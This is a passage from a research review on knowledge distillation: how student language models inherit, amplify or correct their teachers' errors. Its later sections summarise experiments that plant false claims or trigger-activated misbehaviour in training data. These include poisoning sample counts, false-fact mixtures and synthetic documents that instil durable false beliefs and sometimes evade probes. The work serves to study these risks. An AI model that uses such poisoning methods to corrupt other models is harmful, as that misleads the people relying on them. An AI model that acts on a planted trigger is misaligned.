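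Changing the proportions affected the two kinds of error differently. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%. When the errors were consistent, the models favoured them if they were more common. In Krestnikov's tests of the smallest models, they favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

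### Why the usual test exaggerates

Tests for a preference usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model scores the correct one higher. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and, because it can't predict which of ten wrong answers will appear, gives each of those 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the model has no overall preference for right over wrong. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the pairwise score was 87.4%, or 37 points above chance, compared with 9 points on the fuller measure.

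This splitting can still help a student when it generates text, because the correct answer can be the most probable one even with less than half of the total probability. Krestnikov tested the models on 500 problems, with each model always choosing the most probable next token. At 12 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 46.7%, compared with 31.7% for models trained on a false rule. At 86 million, the figures were 52.8% and 35.5%. None of the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, so all their correct answers came from algebra and differentiation.

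Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours the truth because truth is easier to compress. One rule generates all the correct solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. Two experiments meant to support this idea became negative controls because the pairwise figures rose without a matching rise in the share.

The first used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. More rules should be harder to compress, which should strengthen the preference for correct solutions. In the smallest models, going from one rule to two raised the pairwise result from 47% to 79%, and ten rules raised it to 90%. But the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, and it fell to 38.7% with ten. The second rule made it harder to guess which wrong solution would appear, and in the pairwise test that uncertainty looked like a preference for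 the correct solution.

In the second experiment, a single false rule added an offset to the first product in each problem. The offset came from a list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and longer lists gave the model more to store. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the wrong one in the text, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% with one offset to 71.8% with 64. When he counted every wrong solution the rule could have produced, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Models that had not learned the list were spreading their probability over its entries. Compression may still help explain why models favour correct answers over random errors, but neither experiment measures its role.

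### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only how one was chosen for the training text. The models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn to predict the wrong answer.

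In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random choices, about 5 points above the no-preference level. With the predictable pattern, it was 43.4%, about 7 points below that level. Patterns that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn, and with them the share was about 49%. The contrast held up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% with random errors and 43.7% with predictable ones.

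The correct answer can have a share below 50% and still be more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern selected. When Krestnikov compared only these two answers at 474 million parameters, the correct one held 65% of the probability. Combined with the correct answer's overall share, this implies that the selected wrong answer received roughly 23% and all the other wrong answers about a third. The predictable pattern may have taught the models the false answers or made their arithmetic predictions less certain. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the random and predictable versions also contained different problems.

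A consistent error does not always do as well as the correct solution. The simplest version of the offset experiment added the same constant to the first product in every problem. Each problem had only one possible wrong solution, which was the same length as the correct one, yet the correct solution came out ahead, at 55.6% with 86 million parameters and 62.6% with 3.5 million. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that should matter.

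Krestnikov also tried the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, a program replaced each name, place or date with a random one of the same type. In the other, the program applied the same substitutions throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Krestnikov trained the models on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs, then tested them on 2,000 new pairs.

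This experiment used the pairwise test because no one could list every possible false version of a paragraph. Consistent substitutions allow only one false version, so 50% still means no preference, and the models scored between 45.9% and 48.7%. For random substitutions they scored about 70%, but this isn't evidence of a preference for truth, since a model without one would pick the true paragraph in nearly every comparison. Even the consistent result is less certain than the mathematical ones, because the false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average and too few pairs had equal lengths to correct for this.

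### A student of GPT-4o

Real teachers make both random and systematic errors. In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that can read images, to label 9,000 plotted curves. The ten possible answers included "linear increase", "exponential decay" and "sigmoid", an S-shaped curve. GPT-4o labelled 81.7% of the training curves correctly. The student was trained on those labels, but it read the underlying numbers instead of the picture. It identified 93.1% of new curves correctly, while GPT-4o identified 80.2%.

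The researchers then replaced GPT-4o's labels with ones that were 80% correct and had random errors. A student trained on these reached 99.5% accuracy. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, but the student made roughly thirteen times as many mistakes when trained on GPT-4o's labels as when trained on those with random errors.

Many of the mistakes the student inherited involved cubic functions. GPT-4o mislabelled some cubic curves but labelled most of the curves near them correctly, and the student largely corrected those errors. But GPT-4o labelled most of the curves in one distinct group of cubics as sigmoid, and the student learned to do the same. Because the student learned the majority label among similar curves, a teacher's overall accuracy on cubic functions would not show which errors the student would inherit.

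Random errors also did harm when they were frequent enough. With 40% of the labels correct, the student averaged 47.2%, and results varied widely between runs. The correct label was still far more common than any single wrong one, so in theory a student with unlimited data would have done much better, but nine thousand curves were evidently too few.

### From digits to facts about the world

The results with 80% wrong labels depend on features that thousands of images share, so they give little reason to expect the same for an arbitrary fact such as Varnholt's founding date.

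The failure to filter out consistent errors seems more likely to carry over. If a text replaces France with Japan throughout, the false version is about as consistent as the true one, and a student model with no other information has little basis for rejecting it. A real teacher's misconceptions are rarely so consistent. For example, a false founding date of 1874 for Varnholt may conflict with an account of a fire there in 1860. Krestnikov found that adding cross-checks from other subjects made models favour the truth over a consistent false rule more often, but measured this only with the pairwise test.

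Of these experiments, the one in *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to ordinary factual knowledge. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the facts differed between the two styles. When the styles were newspaper and novel, the model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version in 64% of the tests, and in 80% of those about birth dates. It also gave a higher probability to correctly spelled text than to misspelled text, though this tendency was weaker.

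Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they attributed some biographies to invented newspapers and made one group of newspapers agree more often with the other biographies. The model came to favour that group, even for people it had no other evidence about. A student can therefore use the reliability of a source to choose between conflicting claims, which it could not do in the digit experiments. This could help it discount a teacher that other texts often contradict. But a teacher's writing is usually well spelled and often formal, so the student may also favour a false claim from the teacher over a true one in a casual forum post.

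Li and colleagues used invented people, and Krestnikov's models began with no knowledge at all, so the models in neither study had learned the right answers beforehand. When a strong model learns from a weaker one, the student may already give Varnholt's true date a high probability, which would work against the teacher's error.

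## Distillation experiments with language-model teachers

A real teacher's errors come from its own training, and its student often has knowledge that contradicts them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the case that should favour the student most, in which a strong model learns from a weak one. They used a family of models built like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

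For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success is

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

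Students outperformed their teachers in almost every combination, but the margins varied:

- On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers. The largest students often recovered more than 50%.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered up to about 40% when the teacher was not much smaller than the student, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers.
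- When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

In the theory of transcendence, a vote among the experts' answers makes the student better. In these experiments, much of the improvement seems to come from what the student learned in pretraining. The largest models could already do many of the language tasks, since showing them five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. Such a model mainly learns from the teacher's labels which task to perform, and it can learn this even when many of the labels are wrong.

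*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes these gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher and the student know different things. Its example is a teacher with 70% accuracy that raises a student's accuracy from 60% to 75%. If the student knew only things that the teacher also knew, their combined knowledge would cover 70% of the questions. If their knowledge were independent, it would cover 88%, more than enough for a score of 75%. To see whether similarity predicts how much the student gains, the researchers compared the two models' answers before training, for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks.

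### Counting the errors a student copies

A student can outperform its teacher and still copy many of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the two models gave the same answer. When there are only two possible answers, this agreement and the two accuracies determine how many errors the models share:

both wrong = (1 + agreement − teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy) ÷ 2.

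Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student is right 80% of the time, and they agree on 80% of the questions. Both are then wrong on 15% of the questions. The student has copied half of the teacher's errors, corrected the other half, and made new errors on 5% of the questions.

Burns and colleagues found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, students' agreement with their teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the students repeat some of the teacher's errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. In a preliminary experiment with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

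The researchers then changed the training formula to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's agreement with the teacher fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student corrected more than half of the teacher's errors. The method slightly hurt smaller students, which presumably had less correct knowledge to be confident in.

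Part of the student's advantage also depends on stopping training early enough. When the teacher was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes before they had seen every label once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited labels from the teacher to imitate it perfectly and not outperform it.

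### When closer imitation stops helping

A student can also move away from the truth when its teacher is the better model. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) used a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as an "oracle" to stand in for the truth. The teachers and students had between 77 million and 800 million parameters, and both first learned from a limited set of the oracle's answers. The student then learned to match the teacher's word probabilities on a larger set of prompts, which asked for summaries, translations or responses to instructions. Throughout training, the researchers measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's and from the oracle's.

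In one test, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote a fixed set of summaries, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on them 50 times over. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then moved away from it. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on its training examples, because the student also kept getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

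The problem disappeared when the researchers generated new answers for every pass, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. It also did not arise when they trained for only one to three passes over the fixed set.

To find out why, they kept the number of answers the same but drew them from only half or a fifth of the prompts. The student approached the teacher at almost the same rate but ended up further from the oracle. Using all the prompts and collecting two or three answers to each brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. This is probably because a student trained on the same answers fifty times learns their accidental features. Those features vary among fresh answers, so the student picks up only the teacher's consistent patterns.

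Fresh data therefore can't remove a systematic error, because a student that matched its teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is. Because the oracle is a language model, the experiment measures differences in probabilities over text, not the number of false statements. The results are more informative about how to train a student than about which facts it will get wrong.

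The researchers also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. When plotted against training time on logarithmic scales, the student's distance from the teacher followed a straight line with fresh answers, but with fixed answers it departed from that line at about the time the hacking began.

### What translation students inherit

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) compared the student with both its teacher and a baseline, a model of the student's size trained on the original human translations. They needed the baseline to tell whether distillation had caused a fault, because a small model might have developed the same fault anyway. The teacher was a larger model trained on the same human translations, and the student was trained on the teacher's translations of the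 same source sentences. The study covered five language pairs, each with 12 million to 48 million sentence pairs.

The students translated better than the baselines, but they also had more of certain faults:

- They reproduced the original human translations word for word 3.4% more often, although they had never seen them directly. The teacher's text contained only about 18% of those translations.
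- Among the translations they reproduced, the share that they could complete after seeing three quarters of the source sentence or less was 57% higher.
- They got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often on average, although the increase varied widely and did not occur from Polish to English.

These faults are rare. The students got stuck on 0.073% of sentences when translating from French to German, the baselines on 0.045% and the teachers on 0.018%. Small size accounts for part of the difference between student and teacher, since the baselines also got stuck more often than the teachers. Distillation seems to account for the rest.

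Some of the student's errors came from the teacher's text, but the teacher did not make them itself, so testing it would not have revealed them. One source line read "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net". When the researchers cut it off after "Dominican", the teacher translated only the remaining words, but the student added the web address from memory because it had learned the teacher's translation of the full line.

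The same students corrected other errors. Where the original data paired a sentence with a bad translation, the students produced better translations than the teachers or the baselines, according to an automatic quality measure. They also rarely copied translations that the teachers produced with very low confidence, and often improved on them. These results fit the earlier ones on random errors.

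Dankers and Raunak reduced the inherited faults by briefly fine-tuning the teacher on 500,000 sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the original data. Students then trained on its output got stuck 59% less often, with almost no change in translation quality. Fine-tuning the teacher on random sentence pairs did not have this effect.

### When the teacher knows more

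Most developers distil from a model stronger than their own. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim on models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main training set had nearly 90,000 conversations and answers from ChatGPT on all kinds of subjects. For a second set, ChatGPT wrote and answered 6,000 short factual questions in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

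| Score on Natural Questions | Before imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so neither student reached its teacher's level. Training on the general conversations made both students worse at factual questions but much closer to ChatGPT in style. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same overview, list of differences and summary layout as ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong.

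The fall in scores probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions counts only exact matches with a short reference answer, so a student that has learned to write long, conversational replies can lose marks for a correct answer. The 6,000 short answers may also have raised scores partly by teaching the student the expected format. Their questions were modelled on the benchmark but generated separately, so they can't have taught the student many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a way of drawing out knowledge that a model already has, which agrees with the results from weak teachers.

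This explains much of the difference between the two sets of experiments. When a large model learns a language task from a small one, it often has enough knowledge to detect wrong labels. LLaMA had far less knowledge than ChatGPT, and training on ChatGPT's answer about one subject did not give it the facts about another.

A rule can make up for missing knowledge, as it did for the student that learned to classify curves from GPT-4o's labels. Varnholt's founding date can't be worked out from a rule, so a student that doesn't already know it can only adopt the teacher's answer, or guess if the teacher never gives one.

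The chess puzzles show that a task with rules can be hard to learn from a weak teacher. The smallest teachers may have chosen too few good moves for a pattern to emerge. It is also unclear why students gained so little when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Whether a task depends on knowledge or rules helps predict whether a student will outperform its teacher, but it doesn't determine by how much.

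### New facts at the expense of old ones

If the student lacks the teacher's knowledge, a developer might try to add it by fine-tuning on more of the teacher's answers. But Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that as models learned new facts through fine-tuning, they began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. They sorted questions by how reliably the model answered them before fine-tuning.

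Kaplan and colleagues used the same method in the experiment where accuracy on old facts fell by about 15 percentage points. They also explain why names matter so much. In their account, a model stores a fact by linking an internal representation of its subject to an answer. Learning that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece also changes the model's score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan:

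change in score = learning rate × strength of the push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

The overlap measures how similar the model's representations of the two names are. Kaplan and colleagues tested its effect by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 invented places with four kinds of name. Random strings, which overlapped least with real cities, lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by 2.1 percentage points. The drop was 3.8 and 7.2 points for the two kinds that mixed real fragments with random ones, and 10.3 points for names built entirely from pieces of real ones. With a million places whose names resembled real ones, the drop reached 39 points.

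Nothing in the formula depends on whether the new fact is true, so fact-checking the teacher's answers would not prevent this harm.

Self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, prevents most of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then fine-tuned it on known and unknown facts, with a penalty whenever its word probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Limiting how far the parameters could move worked much less well.

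Another remedy is to update only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A model trained this way learned the question format and kept 93% of its old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. This suits a developer who wants the student to copy the form of the teacher's answers without the facts in them.

Both remedies also worked on text from a real teacher. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written.

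| Training on Alpaca | Accuracy on old facts | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the student's reply. Ordinary fine-tuning did much less harm here than in the experiment with isolated facts, probably because general instructions contain fewer unfamiliar facts. Neither remedy involves checking the new text for errors. With self-distillation, the student would presumably learn a false date from the teacher as readily as a true one, and the penalty would also preserve any errors the student started with.

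### How often a teacher favours the wrong answer

In some forms of distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities determine which ones training encourages. *Distillation Traps and Guards* examines how reliable this guidance is. The researchers collected sixteen attempts at each question from a student and compared the correct attempts with the wrong ones. For each attempt, they summed log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. A lower total means a smaller training penalty. The table shows how often a wrong attempt had a lower penalty than a correct attempt at the same question.

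| Teacher | Harder maths | Common sense | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 27% | 39% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 26% | 39% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 39% | 37% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 39% | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 38% | 32% | 50% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are collections of difficult exam questions on many subjects. On SuperGPQA, the Qwen teachers favoured the wrong attempt more often than the right one, and the largest teacher did so most often. Differences in length may explain some of this, because a longer answer can accumulate a penalty over more tokens. Even so, choosing a larger teacher from the same family does not seem to be a dependable way to get better guidance.

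Distillation from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 30% to 46%. But the share of questions that the student got right at least once in sixteen attempts stayed at 68%. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, but the result suggests that the student became better at choosing answers it could already produce. Two other training methods raised that share to between 76% and 78%, so they may have taught the student something more. All three methods made the student less accurate on moderately difficult maths problems.

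The paper's examples of students that confidently invent answers come from a much more artificial test. The researchers trained teachers to be "undistillable" by rewarding them both for correct answers and for text to which a smaller model would assign a low probability. The altered 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 65% of the moderately difficult maths problems, compared with 63% for the original. But its student's accuracy on those problems fell from 53% to 22%, and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 74% to 26%.

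A teacher's own test scores are therefore a poor guide to what its students will learn, but the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary teacher passes on overconfidence. When the researchers instead trained the teacher to write text to which a smaller model assigned higher probability, its student scored 62% on the same maths problems, up from 50% with the original teacher but just below the original teacher's own score.

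### Probabilities instead of single answers

A student that sees only one answer to each question doesn't learn how uncertain the teacher was, so training on the teacher's probabilities might reduce hallucination. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* with three pairs of models. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their teachers had 13, 32 or 70 billion. They compared students given ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and responses, with the same students trained on Dolly while also learning to match their teachers' word probabilities.

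The researchers then had every student summarise news articles from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One program estimated whether the article supported the summary (consistency). Another used the student's attention to the article while writing to estimate how much of the summary was factual (factual rate). The table gives the change, in percentage points, when the teacher's probabilities had the greatest influence on training.

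| Student | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSum | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | +1.4 | +2.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +0.3 | +1.7 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.0 |

Consistency improved in every case, but by no more than 2.4 points, and several of the changes are smaller than the variation between training runs. The factual rate fell in three of the four tests with Llama models. Probabilities may help a little, but these results don't support a large effect.

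The example of an improvement that Nguyen and colleagues give still contains an error. An article reported that the rugby player Josh Strauss was joining the club Sale Sharks. The student with ordinary fine-tuning left out the news and wrote a history of the club from memory. The distilled student summarised the article but added that the contract was for two years. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but it is a small hallucination, because the article does not mention it.

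All of these tests give the student an article that contains the facts, so they don't measure whether training on the teacher's probabilities makes a student more accurate when it answers from memory. The teacher's uncertainty about a date like Varnholt's would matter most in that case.

### Answering with the manual at hand

A student model that is given a document doesn't need to know the answer to a question. It only has to learn to find the answer in the text and add nothing else, which is closer to learning a rule than a fact. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Winning Big with Small Models*, using questions about the manual for a Samsung television. They gave the student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a passage from the manual with each question.

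Lewis and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. The first had 534 questions written by human annotators, and the second had 416 questions that either GPT-4o or Llama 3 itself had generated from the same parts of the manual. They call the first kind crowdsourced, but Llama 3 wrote the answers to the human questions too. The experiment therefore compares human questions with generated ones, and provides little evidence about whether people or models write more accurate answers. In each version below, either a person or GPT-4o had corrected the answers before training.

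Three linguistics students then judged 100 answers from each model:

| Model | Answers with hallucinations | Good answers, including justified "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 13 | 75 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by hand | 14 | 69 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 70 |
| Questions and answers from GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Questions and answers from Llama 3 | 7 | 82 |
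| The same, plus 100 unanswerable examples | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 9 | 88 |

Students trained on generated questions hallucinated less, but the difference between 14 and 7 hallucinations in 100 answers could easily be due to chance. Only the student with the unanswerable examples gave significantly more good answers than the original Llama 3. It also did better than GPT-4o by three answers in 100, too few to show that it was the better model.

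Llama 3 learned about as well from its own text as from GPT-4o's. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the familiar style of its own answers made up for GPT-4o's greater ability. To test this, they built two training sets, each with half of its examples from GPT-4o and half from Llama 3. One set favoured the examples that were most predictable to Llama 3, and the other favoured the least predictable. In answers to a larger set of human questions, an automatic fact-checker judged that the manual supported 91% of the claims from the student trained on the more predictable set and 88% of those from the other student. The difference was statistically significant but small.

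The unanswerable examples dealt with induced guessing directly. The researchers paired a question with a random passage from the manual and had Llama 3 write a reply saying that it couldn't find the information there. A teacher's gaps in knowledge rarely match its student's, which is a problem when teaching the student to admit ignorance about questions it answers from memory. These examples avoid that problem because both models see the same passage, so an "I don't know" that is right for the teacher is also right for the student.

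## Experiments that plant false claims in training text

After ordinary distillation, it is hard to tell whether a student's wrong answer came from the teacher's text, from pretraining or from a guess. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a false claim of their choice to the training text a known number of times and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the true version. Most of these experiments are designed to study deliberate attacks or ways of editing a model's knowledge, but they also provide the best figures on how much false text it takes to change a model's belief.

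### Three ways to measure a dose

Suppose a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 200 statements of Varnholt's founding date, each 20 tokens long, and 50 of them give the wrong year, 1874. These false statements total 1,000 tokens, which is 0.000001% of the training set, but they make up 25% of the statements about the date. Adding another 100 billion tokens of unrelated text would halve their share of the training set and leave the other two figures unchanged. Adding another 200 statements with the correct date would halve their share of the statements about the date and have almost no effect on their share of the training set.

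For one kind of attack, the absolute number of planted examples seems to matter most. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting examples that taught them to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Nearly the same number of examples worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. Ordinary text does not contradict what a model learns about a trigger, but it does contradict a false date, and a larger collection will usually contain more statements of the true one.

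### 52 facts in four mixtures

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired the true answers for 52 well-established facts with plausible false ones, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 78 as the atomic number of gold. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text that stated these answers in the styles of encyclopedias, news, forums, academic writing and social media. Across runs, they varied the share of false statements about each fact, using 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

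To track a model's preference during training, the researchers calculated

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question),

where each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If a model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Marseille 15%, the difference is about 1.4. If training changes these to 30% and 45%, the difference is −0.4, and the belief counts as flipped. The sign records only which answer is ahead. A fall from 99% against 1% to 51% against 49% would not count as a flip, although very little of the model's preference would be left.

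The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false and 27–33% of the time when half were. When 90% or more were false, the rate was above 55% at every model size and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false statements, which is about twice the rate in the detailed results at 50%.

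These rates seem to describe the models' written answers, because typically another 25–35% were ambiguous, and the log-probability measure has no such category. If 30% of answers were ambiguous in each case, the false answer made up roughly 10% of the clear answers in the first mixture, 43% in the second and 85% in the last two. The models therefore came close to reproducing the proportions in the new text, even though they should have learned the facts well in pretraining.

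Preferences stayed level for long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. When every statement was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow 1,024 tokens per step, which makes it about a million, or 20,000 per fact. They suggest the false association stays latent until exposure passes a threshold. The measure may explain part of the pattern. Even if two probabilities change steadily, one overtakes the other at a single moment, and facts that appear equally often may reach that moment at about the same time.

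The models also used the false answers in explanations. Early in training, one justified giving helium the atomic number 4 by saying that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Their common-sense reasoning also got much worse. A control model trained without the false statements declined far less, so training on a narrow set of facts did not cause all of the damage.

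The training text contained only statements of these facts. If the same false statements were mixed with ordinary documents, the other text could counteract the damage, and the student might learn the false claims more slowly.

### Building a world around the claim

Training text can also surround a false claim with supporting detail. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the output of a teacher model that was deliberately wrong. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim was true. The teacher then planned, wrote and revised documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In the main experiments, the researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on one claim at a time.

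They tested 24 claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the student already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the student's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the student's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
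| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth with three kinds of test. One kind, tests of generality, checks whether the model uses a false claim without being asked about it. One such claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally used the false claims in such tasks, but used the egregious ones less consistently. A language model judged the responses and skipped unclear ones, so the scores leave out cases where the belief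 had no visible effect.

To test whether the model would stop asserting a planted claim, the researchers told it that its fine-tuning had included something false, asked it to find the mistake in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model still asserted most claims outside the egregious class. Letting it reason for longer made little difference. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

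The third test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It gave similar results when the researchers only put a false claim in the model's instructions, even though the model often abandoned those claims when questioned. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

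A stricter probe, trained specifically to find planted falsehoods in a smaller model, identified most of them but missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even when it succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

### How many documents it took

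Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false claims typically took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. They tested no sizes in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Adding documents continued to strengthen the effect for egregious claims after the plausible ones had taken hold.

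For plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a larger set. But for one egregious claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents while keeping the amount of training the same lowered the belief score from 80% to 50%.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Paraphrases were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but more varied documents made it much more likely to use the claim in related reasoning. Fifty rewordings of Varnholt's false date might therefore teach a student model to answer 1874, while a guidebook, a school history and an account of the centenary would give it more occasions to use the date.

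The researchers also took vague documents that sometimes contradicted the false world and had a model revise them in different ways. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more clearly substantially strengthened the trained model's belief, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

It also made little difference whether Slocum and colleagues' documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Sources did matter in Li and colleagues' study, where models favoured newspapers that usually agreed with other texts. Their training text contained two versions of each fact, so the source helped a model choose between them. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same version, so the model had no such choice to make during fine-tuning.

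Synthetic conversations instilled false beliefs as effectively as documents did when the researchers trained the model on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, as is usual in fine-tuning, produced weaker beliefs. A student model may therefore learn a falsehood more easily from a teacher's documents than from its answers, at least when the questions also mention the falsehood.

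### Why blatant falsehoods stayed brittle

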